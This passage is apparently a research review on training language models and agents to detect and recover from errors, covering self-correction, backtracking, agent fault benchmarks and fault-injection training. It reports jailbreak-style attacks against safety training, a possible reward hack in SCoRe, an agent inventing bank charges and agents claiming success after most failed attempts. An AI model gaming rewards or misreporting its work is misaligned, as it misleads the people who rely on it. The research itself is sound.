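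*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks wrong first answers and trains on the critique and revision that follow. If the critique finds the first answer correct, the example ends there, so the model also learns when not to revise. For coding agents, *SWE-Lego* (2026) automatically masks steps that triggered an error message, except when the agent was running tests or reproducing a bug. This masking improved performance by more than 2 points.

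*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models pre-trained on school mathematics problems with mistakes and retries generally did not need masking, even when the retry rate was as high as 0.5.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, made training examples out of a model's own failures.

1. The model attempts each of about 3,000 hard mathematics problems eight times, and a program marks the answers.
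2. The software cuts each failed attempt at its midpoint and discards the second half.
3. The model continues from the cut five times.
4. The software keeps the continuations that reach the right answer and trains the model on them, with the first half masked.

For comparison, they trained the same model on solutions that were correct from the start. Both sets had 6,000 examples. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model on five of the seven tests.

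| Test | Before training | Correct solutions only | Recoveries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 53.0% | 54.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 49.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 36.5% |

Recovery training did better on all seven tests, and again on all seven with a 14-billion-parameter model, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. Every test starts from the question alone, so these are gains in clean performance.

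The recoveries may not explain all of the improvement. They came only from problems that the model had failed at least once, and those problems were probably harder on average than the ones in the comparison set. Also, no one checked whether the mistake was in the first half of each failed attempt. If it came later, the example is just the second half of a correct solution.

With 10,000 examples, the gap on AIME 2025 widened, with the recovery model scoring 43.3% and the model trained on correct solutions scoring 30.0%. But the recovery set included a second round of examples, built from continuations that had failed again. Without them, the recovery model scored 33.3%. A mixture of 4,000 correct solutions and 6,000 recoveries did best on four of five tests, so the two kinds of example seem to complement each other.

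Cutting off the failed attempts at three-quarters of their length instead of half lowered scores on five of the seven tests. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) suggests why. A 4-billion-parameter model continued its failed solutions 16 times from each of ten evenly spaced points. In the examples shown, it often succeeded from the early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later point and stayed low.

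### Rewarding a better second attempt

Training a model on examples of corrected mistakes can teach it to fix mistakes it no longer makes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. The model answered a mathematics problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. Before any training in self-correction, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

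Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a stored set of mistakes but worse at correcting its own. DAgger addresses the same mismatch in robots and games. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the second attempt solved the mismatch, but the model still rarely changed its answer. It could earn as much reward by giving the best possible answer first and repeating it as by correcting a bad one, so the objective gave it no particular reason to learn correction.

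Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, so there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1. If the bonus also counts towards the first attempt, the model could score higher by getting that attempt wrong and then correcting it. The experiment showed no sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

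| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning on repairs | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Training for a single attempt gave the most accurate first answers, 1.8 percentage points ahead of SCoRe's, but its second answers were 5 points less accurate than SCoRe's. The 1.8-point lead is nine problems out of 500 and could be chance. SCoRe's second answers were also 2.6 points more accurate than the best first answers, though the model had to generate about twice as much text to produce them.

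Instead of writing corrections, a model could make more independent attempts. Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches using 32 answers per problem and choosing the final answer by majority vote. Independent attempts alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the answers for first attempts and half for corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

### Backtracking or starting again

Comparing the two approaches by number of answers ignores how long the answers are. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared them at equal computation and found that which one works better depends on the task. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown with four numbers to combine, and on hard Sudoku boards with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

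A search program first worked through each puzzle, following one option until it failed and then returning to the last choice. The backtracking model learned from complete records of these searches. The direct model learned from the same records with the dead ends removed, so it saw only correct solutions.

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in the dataset | 500,000 | 3 million |
| Share the search program solved | 57% | 98% |
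| Examples for the direct model | 285,000 | 2.8 million |
| Model size (parameters) | 17 million | 38 million |
| Better at equal computation | Direct | Backtracking |

On each of 200 new test puzzles, the backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model made many separate attempts and succeeded if any was right, since a program can easily check a finished puzzle.

Long searches take a lot of computation because a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. One search of 4,096 tokens needs about 16 times as many comparisons as sixteen attempts of 256 tokens each. As the computing budget grew, the direct model's accuracy kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, while the backtracking model's gains tapered off.

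Qin and colleagues found two reasons the backtracking model did worse than the direct model on Countdown. The first was that it imitated the search program's mistakes along with its corrections, and tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where the program had made many. The direct model, which was trained without examples of search, found most of its solutions within ten attempts. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved the backtracking model, but it still did not outperform the direct one.

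The second cause was needless length. The records spelled out every step, including some the model could have worked out internally. When Qin and colleagues left out one intermediate step of the search, the backtracking model did about as well as the direct model. Most of the loss on Countdown therefore came from how the training examples presented backtracking, rather than from the ability to backtrack itself.

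Larger models did not fix these problems. Across four sizes from 3 million to 144 million parameters, the direct model improved with size on Countdown, while the backtracking model stayed near the limit set by a search program that solved only 57% of puzzles. On Sudoku, where the program solved nearly every puzzle, both models improved with size.

Solution length also matters. A Countdown solution has three operations, while these Sudoku boards need about 60 entries. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, a fresh attempt succeeds about 86% of the time over three steps but only 5% over 60. Backtracking keeps the entries that are already correct. Qin and colleagues found that backtracking helps more on tasks with a deeper search.

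They then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, on puzzles the models had already seen. The backtracking model found better ways to search and improved at every computing budget. With its longest searches, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, well above the 57% solved by the program it had learned from. The direct model solved about 42% on its first attempt, but these were puzzles it could previously solve within 64 attempts. Its solutions also became less varied, as often happens under GRPO, so further attempts now added little.

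### A command for going back

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, gave models an explicit command for backtracking. At each turn, the model can add a numbered step, finish, or return to an earlier step and give a reason.

Training starts with correct solutions. The model explores from various points in them while a program checks its steps. Each failed branch becomes a training example in which the right action is to return to the last step that could still lead to a solution. When the model is later used, the software deletes each abandoned branch but leaves a short note about why it failed, so the model is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

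| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest boards | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

(The paper's summary gives the Blocksworld gain as 13 points, but its results show 21.)

The hidden graph is a maze in which the model sees only the exits from its current position. The model can't recognize a dead end until it reaches one, so even a perfect player must sometimes turn back. Clean performance therefore can't be separated from recovery in such a task, and training only on correct paths prepares a model poorly for it.

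The models trained on failed branches also went through repeated rounds of exploration and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recovery data. When Beresnev and colleagues trained a fresh model once on all the examples collected in those rounds, it solved 69% to 74% of the mixed Sudoku boards, depending on the exploration method. A good part of the 17-point gain therefore came from the repeated rounds.

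Too much training on recovery could lower the overall score. With three passes over the failed branches instead of one, the Sudoku models chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles, which can happen if a model continues badly after returning to the right point.

### Deleting unsafe text

The same idea can protect against harmful output. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse in its first few words, which offers little protection once an attacker gets the model past those words. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to detect unsafe text as they write it. The model produces a special token for the kind of violation, then another for the number of tokens to delete. Software removes those tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues its answer. During live output, the software has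 to hold back the last few words briefly to do this.

An earlier version of the method, from 2025, lowered the general quality of answers. Its training data came from a model that had asked and answered its own questions, and Sel and colleagues found many of those answers generic and weak. When a stronger model compared answers in ordinary conversations, it chose the backtracking model's over the standard model's 28.2% of the time. The earlier work had reported no loss on mathematics benchmarks, which did not detect this decline.

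The new recipe takes good answers that the model wrote to real queries, inserts a harmful passage at a plausible point, and trains the model to delete the passage and resume the original answer. The model practises on text of its own usual quality, and the correct continuation is already known. With this data, its answers won 49.4% of comparisons, against 50.6% for the standard model, so the earlier drop in quality had come from the training examples rather than from the ability to backtrack.

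The next stage is reinforcement learning, with another language model as judge. A safe answer earns 1 point, as does one that the model repairs successfully. An unsafe answer loses 1 point, a needless deletion loses 0.5 and a failed repair loses 0.2. If repairs always worked, the model should delete any passage that it estimates is more than about 43% likely to be unsafe.

On a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 24% to 28% of the time against standard models and 1% to 2% of the time against models given the full training. When Sel and colleagues blocked one of the trained models from backtracking, the rate rose from 1% to 18%, so most of its protection came from recovering after it had started to write unsafe text. Attacks that insert harmful material partway through an answer succeeded 68% to 81% of the time against standard models and 3% to 7% of the time against the trained models.

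Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 0.3 points. This is encouraging, but the near-even result in conversations applies to the new data recipe before reinforcement learning, and the earlier loss had not shown up on benchmarks of this type.

### Correction without outside feedback

The checkers in these methods have access to the right answer or can detect a violation, but most of them work only during training. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model can find its own mistakes afterwards. That year, Huang and colleagues found that models often did worse when asked to criticise and revise their reasoning. They also argued that earlier successes had relied on unfair conditions, such as using the correct answer to decide when to revise. Kumar and colleagues' model showed the same decline before it was trained to correct itself.

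Later tests planted errors in a model's reasoning to see whether it would recover. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a number, an operation or a phrase, and the first model continued without any warning. On school mathematics problems, the results depended strongly on the model:

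| Models | Correct without a planted error | Correct after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary models under 30 billion parameters | 88–91% | 9–12% |
| Two ordinary models of 70 and 72 billion parameters | 95–96% | 42–43% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96% | 89% |

The larger ordinary models often recovered from errors inserted into solutions, even though their developers had not presented them as reasoning models. On harder competition problems, they reached the right answer in just over half of the altered solutions. Silver and colleagues caution that artificial errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

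The position of the answer can also distort such tests. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models of 3 to 8 billion parameters mostly followed the answer stated at the end of a solution. When that final line was correct, they answered correctly at least 95% of the time, even if the reasoning above it was corrupted. A model may therefore seem to have recovered from an error when it has only copied the answer. Cutting the solution after 100 tokens, as Silver and colleagues did, should usually avoid this.

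Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge. The same error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that corrects 60% of the user's errors but only 30% of the same errors when they are its own has a blind spot of 50%, the relative drop in its correction rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models, so these models often knew enough to correct their own errors but didn't. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

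Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89%. This is strong evidence that the models did not correct themselves because they had not been trained to.

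But every reply in Tsui's main test contained an error, so prompting a second look could not spoil a correct answer, as it can in ordinary use. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and on review it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Review then leaves its accuracy unchanged. If the model is right 95% of the time and the other rates stay the same, review lowers its accuracy by nearly 4 points. At a given correction rate, a more accurate model must spoil a smaller share of its right answers for review to help.

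The benefit also varies by task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared how often reasoning models and ordinary models recovered after a detected failure. Reasoning models reached the right answer two to three times as often on tasks that need step-by-step work, but ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) similarly argues for judging self-correction task by task instead of asking whether it works in general.

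The early claim that models can't correct themselves is therefore too broad, particularly for reasoning models, but outside information still helps a great deal. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), models of three sizes worked on some of the hardest problems in a mathematics test, continuing from reasoning that contained a confirmed error. Some also received the correct solution, and others received the solution to a different problem. The correct solution raised the recovery rate by 60 to 70 points, so models given the unrelated solution recovered in at most about 40% of cases. The unrelated solution helped no more than having no solution at all.

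## How current agents respond to faults and to their own errors

When a language model detects an error in its reasoning, it can write a correction and continue. An agent's mistakes also change things outside the text, so the charge for a wrong booking stays on the user's card until the agent cancels it. To recover, an agent usually has to detect the problem, change its plan, avoid repeating what failed, and still reach the goal.

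The booking agent could fail at any of these stages. It may overlook an overcharge, or notice it but search for hotels as planned instead of cancelling. It may keep calling a withdrawn search tool until it runs out of steps. Or it may cancel the overpriced ticket, find a cheaper one and never pay for it. All four runs count as failures in a success rate, but each needs a different remedy.

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) put 14 agents into a survival game for seven hours. The agents eventually overcame nearly every problem that produced an error message, though one had 468 building sites rejected as invalid before it found a permitted one. They missed easy steps when no error message appeared. Five agents built all 37 pieces of a shelter, but two of them, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never fitted the door lock, which requires only two units of wood and one of stone. Each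 agent played only once, so differences between them may be due to chance.

An agent can also recover from an error without visibly noticing it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that browsed redundantly, then resolved the error by continuing with the task, without diagnosing it. Noticing errors and recovering from them therefore need to be measured separately.

### Faults with and without an error message

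*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the stages separately in 1,920 trials. Six models attempted 24 tasks in simulated services such as a file system, a travel-booking site and a trading platform. Most trials included one of four kinds of planned fault. Three kinds produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

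Kraishan used a language model to judge from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether the environment's final state matched that of a separate fault-free run by the same agent model.

| Fault | Noticed | Same end state | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not measured | 0.0 |
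| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when a value was wrong, they truly detected about 44% of the wrong values.

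Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, because the models generate text partly at random. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery compared with that baseline. A researcher who assumed that fault-free runs always match would have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of the other three faults.

The 60.4% for wrong values may overstate recovery. If an agent reads a wrong arrival time and passes it on to the user but still leaves the correct booking in the system, this measure would count the run as recovered.

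Agents often called the same tool three times in a row, but they usually changed the request. They repeated an identical call three times in fewer than 2% of faulted trials.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce. Only the Qwen pair clearly showed both the lower rate of noticing and the higher rate of changing action. A reasoning model that spotted a fault and changed course without saying so would count as not noticing, which may explain part of the pattern. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the current frontier.

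For a given kind of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed it, though part of that link came from differences between models. Across all faults, the recovery rates were nearly equal, at 55.6% when agents noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't, because agents noticed wrong values least often but recovered from them relatively often. When Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check every tool result, detection did not improve.

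### Mistakes that surface many steps later

An agent's own mistakes can be harder to notice than a broken tool. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots. In one run, an agent that had to list a user's recurring bank charges skipped the real records at step 14 and invented the charges. The error became apparent 50 steps later, when the invented charges were already in a saved memo and a draft post on a social network.

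Six agents attempted 184 long tasks three times each. For every task that an agent failed all three times, annotators found the decisive mistake in one run and repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The software then replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake and returned control to the same agent without a warning. This produced 2,250 starting points. A run counted as recovered only if the agent completed the whole task.

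| Agent | Success from a clean start | Noticed the error | Average steps before noticing | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 37.7% | 9.3 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 33.1% | 12.1 | 23.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 30.9% | 12.4 | 12.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 28.1% | 42.1 | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 19.8% | 30.3 | 0.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 20.2% | 33.4 | 0.4% |

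The delays cover only runs in which the agent took over immediately after the mistake and eventually noticed it.

About a fifth of the original mistakes were slips such as a wrong click. The rest were mostly misread information, bad plans and wrong decisions about when to stop, which leave nothing obviously wrong on the screen. When agents took over immediately after the mistake, 33 of their 48 recoveries were from slips. Without help, they never recovered from a planning error.

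Hu and colleagues then repeated the test with hints. Without hints, the three strongest agents together recovered in 18.0% of cases. Warning them that an earlier step contained an error raised this to 24.3%, and naming the step, the application and the type of error raised it to 36.8%. Finding the mistake was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the agents still failed in most cases even when told where it was.

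When the mistake lay in a different application, unaided agents went back to that application in only 33% of runs. In the other runs, they worked on the later documents, and none of those runs recovered. Agents given the mistake's location went back in 93% of runs, but only about one in ten of those runs succeeded.

Each agent could see only its 20 most recent screenshots, and none recovered when it took control 25 steps after the mistake. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agent no longer being able to see the screenshot of the mistake. The evidence is weak for the three strongest agents, which had only 19 such cases between them. When they took control 20 steps after the mistake, they recovered in 3 of 30 cases. At that rate, the chance of failing all 19 would be about 14%.

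### Correcting the error and completing the task

An agent can complete a task without correcting a mistake it made along the way, and the reverse is also possible. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restored 129 situations in which an agent had just made a natural error, and had up to 12 models continue from each one. In tasks across personal apps, 84 runs passed the benchmark's ordinary test, but the original error remained in 40 of them, including some in which the user had paid twice.

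Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent corrects the error, finishes the task and leaves protected data intact. In tasks with a live simulated user, it must also tell the user about the error. The best model recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with guidance on the repair. Those rates include 15 situations in which no available action could undo the error, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%.

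With guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol completed recovery from 13 of 18 customer-service errors that had a known fix. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 18 errors but completed recovery from none. In another set of tasks, open-weight models with guidance corrected the error in 57 runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them.

The kind of help that agents need depends on the task. In that second set, warning the models of an error or showing them its location barely helped, while repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs. Robots in *LEAF* (2026) mostly needed to know why an attempt had failed. When they learned only that it had failed, they repeated the same flawed choice, such as leaving a transparent lid on a container. Frontier models could carry out the repair once they knew the cause. On tasks where the failure was hard to see, agents claimed success after 85%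 of failed attempts.

### What recovery examples did to both scores

Hu and colleagues also tested whether training could teach the missing skills. They trained the Qwen3.5 agent, which had recovered from only 2 of its 571 starting points, on examples from 477 long workflows. They built these workflows by linking simpler desktop tasks so that each task depended on the results of another.

The six agents attempted the workflows and made natural mistakes. From a point after each mistake, the Qwen model tried to finish the task with increasingly detailed hints. After 24 failed attempts, a stronger model tried once. A program checked the results, and the researchers removed the hints from the successful continuations before using them for training. This produced 8,577 recoveries.

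| Training data | Noticed the error | Recovered | Success from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19.8% | 0.35% | 9.2% |
| Clean demonstrations | 22.2% | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 31.9% | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Recoveries from unchecked workflows | 23.8% | 13.0% | 17.2% |

Training on recoveries raised clean performance by 15.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for the same amount of clean demonstrations. It also improved clean scores on two other benchmarks. The stronger model supplied about a fifth of the recoveries, which may account for some of the gain. But recovery also helps when a run starts clean, as the robot studies found.

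Training on clean demonstrations improved clean performance but not recovery. Adding recovery did not reduce clean performance, so recovery looks like a property that training had simply not rewarded. The trained agent still never recovered when it took control 20 or more steps after the mistake.

The last row of the table shows that without the checks on its training workflows, the agent recovered slightly more often but completed fewer tasks from a clean start. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to needless interventions. Every run in the recovery test contained a mistake, as in Tsui's test of self-correction, so a habit of always going back did little harm there.

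### Errors that lead to more errors

Past mistakes can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

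Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost always right on the first turn. Yet its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If it had been right 99% of the time on every turn, this would have taken 69 turns, because

number of turns = ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They then checked whether the model added the next number correctly to its previous total, so earlier mistakes didn't count again. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. One explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

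Even the largest models became less accurate when the history contained errors. The length of the conversation did not cause the drop, because the same models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer to previous answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the accuracy. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, and removing their earlier reasoning from the history may have let them approach each turn afresh. For ordinary models, shortening the visible history helped, but instructions to check earlier work did not reliably solve the problem.

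Reasoning protects models less when they have to examine a failed attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models a wrong solution, told them to check it, and asked for a new one. On ten hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% without the wrong solution to 17.5% with it. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems (88.8% against 88.1%), but on another set it fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. Most models did worse even when told that the solution was wrong. In an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the failed one than the solutions they wrote from scratch were.

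Such models can do better by starting again than by revising their answers. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell when it repeatedly revised its own answers but rose with a majority vote over independent attempts.

Failed attempts can be useful if they reveal something new. *LEAF* compared robots with and without a record of their earlier attempts. In 20% of paired tests, the robot succeeded only with the record, and in 1% it succeeded only without it. A failed grasp can show that a lid is in the way, but a failed calculation may give the model no information it couldn't have worked out by itself.

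Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, followed up the self-conditioning result with an even simpler task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, had to number each record it processed, and it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the model's earlier numbers. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong value 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct number came before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

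A single reminder was less dependable in another experiment, where irrelevant text before each message made the model lose count. Of 15 runs in which the model received one reminder after its first error, five never returned to the correct count and four recovered but later lost it. The reminders came from a program that had the correct count, so an agent would need a reliable outside record to use this method. The model was also following instructions when it continued from the wrong number, because the task required it to carry the previous value forward.

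Current agents recover from many explicit errors. Serval cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation, but the evidence no longer supports this as a general rule.

### Does a higher clean score bring better recovery?

Among the six desktop agents, those with higher clean success were generally better at recovering and at noticing errors. Clean success had a rank correlation of 0.89 with recovery and 0.94 with noticing errors, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly.

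Part of this link comes from the definition of recovery, since an agent that rarely completes a task from a clean start will rarely complete one after a mistake. Dividing the recovery rate by the clean success rate roughly corrects for this. By this measure, GPT 5.5 (0.26) is about as good at recovery as EvoCUA-32B (0.25), although it completes almost five times as many tasks.

The test may also underestimate strong agents. Hu and colleagues counted only mistakes from tasks that an agent had failed three times, which for GPT 5.5 were the 27 hardest. This excluded any mistakes it repaired in successful runs. Such repairs made a large difference in *LEAF*, where GPT-6 Astra held on to only 40% of its first grasps but matched Opus 5.5's success on the first attempt because it fixed its own slips twice as often.

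The training experiment is stronger evidence that the two abilities can develop separately, because clean demonstrations raised one and left the other unchanged. After recovery training, the Qwen agent also recovered from 26 of Kimi-K3's 175 failures, while Kimi-K3 recovered from 21. That difference is small, but Kimi-K3's clean success rate was almost three times the Qwen agent's.

Agents with better clean performance therefore tend to recover more often, but clean performance is a poor predictor of how often an agent will recover. It is least informative about silent faults, where even GPT 5.5 noticed fewer than 40% of its own mistakes.

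## Training agents with injected tool failures

Hu and colleagues' desktop agent learned to recover from mistakes that agents had made on their own. But to prepare an agent for timeouts or withdrawn services, developers usually have to cause the faults deliberately. In fault injection, a program between the agent and its tools intercepts some calls and returns a failure instead of the real result.

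### Setting up a fault

A program that injects tool failures needs a rule for which calls fail. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) keep at least half of the training runs free of injected faults. Training starts with no faults, and they add more and harsher ones each time the success rate in faulty runs comes within 5 percentage points of the rate in fault-free runs.

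They also change how GRPO scores the runs. GRPO normally compares each run with all the others on the same task. Suppose six of eight clean runs succeed, and two of eight runs with injected failures do. In a single group of 16, each success has an advantage of 1. Comparing the runs with injected failures only with each other raises the advantage of their successes to 1.73, so the model learns more from each one.

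Developers choose whether an injected fault lasts for one call or the whole run, and whether it produces an error message or a plausible wrong value that the agent has to notice. They also decide whether the failed call took effect, since a real payment can time out after the bank has charged the card. They usually reward the agent for finishing the task. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), developers trained the 560-billion-parameter model using only faults that left the task solvable, because impossible tasks would have produced misleading rewards.

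The number of faults matters a great deal. Chen, Cai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on simulated food-delivery tasks. The faults included unclear user requests as well as broken tools.

| Training | Success without faults | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| Clean runs only | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Clean and faulty runs | 22.25% | 21.50% |
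| Faults in every run | 14.75% | 13.25% |

Putting faults in every run lowered clean performance by 6.5 points and left the agent worse at handling faults than clean training did. Because the agent was worse at both, this was a failure to learn rather than a trade-off between two abilities. The result fits the earlier finding that frequent tool failures slow reinforcement learning.

### Random faults and blind retrying

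The simplest design makes tool calls fail at random. If each call has an independent 40% chance of failing, an agent that ignores the error message and tries up to three times gets an answer 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Training will reinforce that habit, although it is useless once a provider has withdrawn the tool. An agent that responds sensibly can also earn no reward because its next call happens to fail, so the success rate reflects luck as well as the agent's judgement.

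The benchmark of Zhou and colleagues has a related weakness. Each of its runtime faults clears after the first call, even when the error message is for denied access or a rejected parameter. An agent can therefore get full credit by repeating a correct call, so a high score doesn't show that it can tell a temporary fault from a permanent one.

The benchmark does show how badly clean training can damage persistence. These are results for 3-billion-parameter models, with the second column calculated from the published drops:

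| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a runtime fault |
|---|---|---|
| None for tool use | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The imitating model almost never recovered, which could not be inferred from its clean score. The disturbed examples in the last row contained typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions but no runtime faults. Zhou and colleagues attribute the better recovery of the model in that row to more persistent retrying. The share of failed runs in which the model made no second call fell from 47% to 34%.

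### Bench2Robust: retry, switch or stop

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, decide before each run what kind of recovery it will require.

- **Retry.** No tool is permanently blocked, so repeating a failed call can work.
- **Switch.** One of several equivalent tools is down for the whole run. The agent has to use another, for example by looking up a product by name instead of by number.
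- **Stop.** Every route to a solution is blocked, and the agent should hand the task to a person.

Tools that are not blocked still fail at random. Each call has a 40% chance of one of nine faults, three of which are silent. The software allows at most five random faults per run and at most two in a row on the same tool, so after two consecutive faults, the next call to an unblocked tool always gets a clean response. Retry runs alone would therefore still favour blind repetition, which fails in the switch runs.

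Seven models from four families attempted ten sets of tasks with and without faults. The success rate was lower with faults in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception was a 6-point rise on a set of 50 tasks. That rise and several of the smallest losses are within the noise. Models with similar scores without faults sometimes had very different losses. On one set of retail tasks, GLM-4.7 fell from 60.5% to 29.8%, while MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 64.9% to 56.1%.

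For training, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used this reward:

task completed: R = efficiency × repetition

task not completed: R = 0.3 × (required actions matched / all required actions) × repetition

Efficiency is 1 for runs of up to 12 turns and then falls by 0.02 per turn, to a minimum of 0.3. Repetition is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 after three identical calls and to 0 after four. A success in 17 turns earns 0.9, and a failed run with half of the required actions earns 0.15. Without this partial credit, every attempt at 38% of the training tasks received the same reward, so GRPO-style training could learn nothing from those tasks.

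The curriculum has five phases:

| Phase | Most random faults per run | Retry / switch / stop runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrying | 2 | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 2. Finding alternatives | 2 | 80% / 20% / 0% |
| 3. Switching | 5 | 60% / 40% / 0% |
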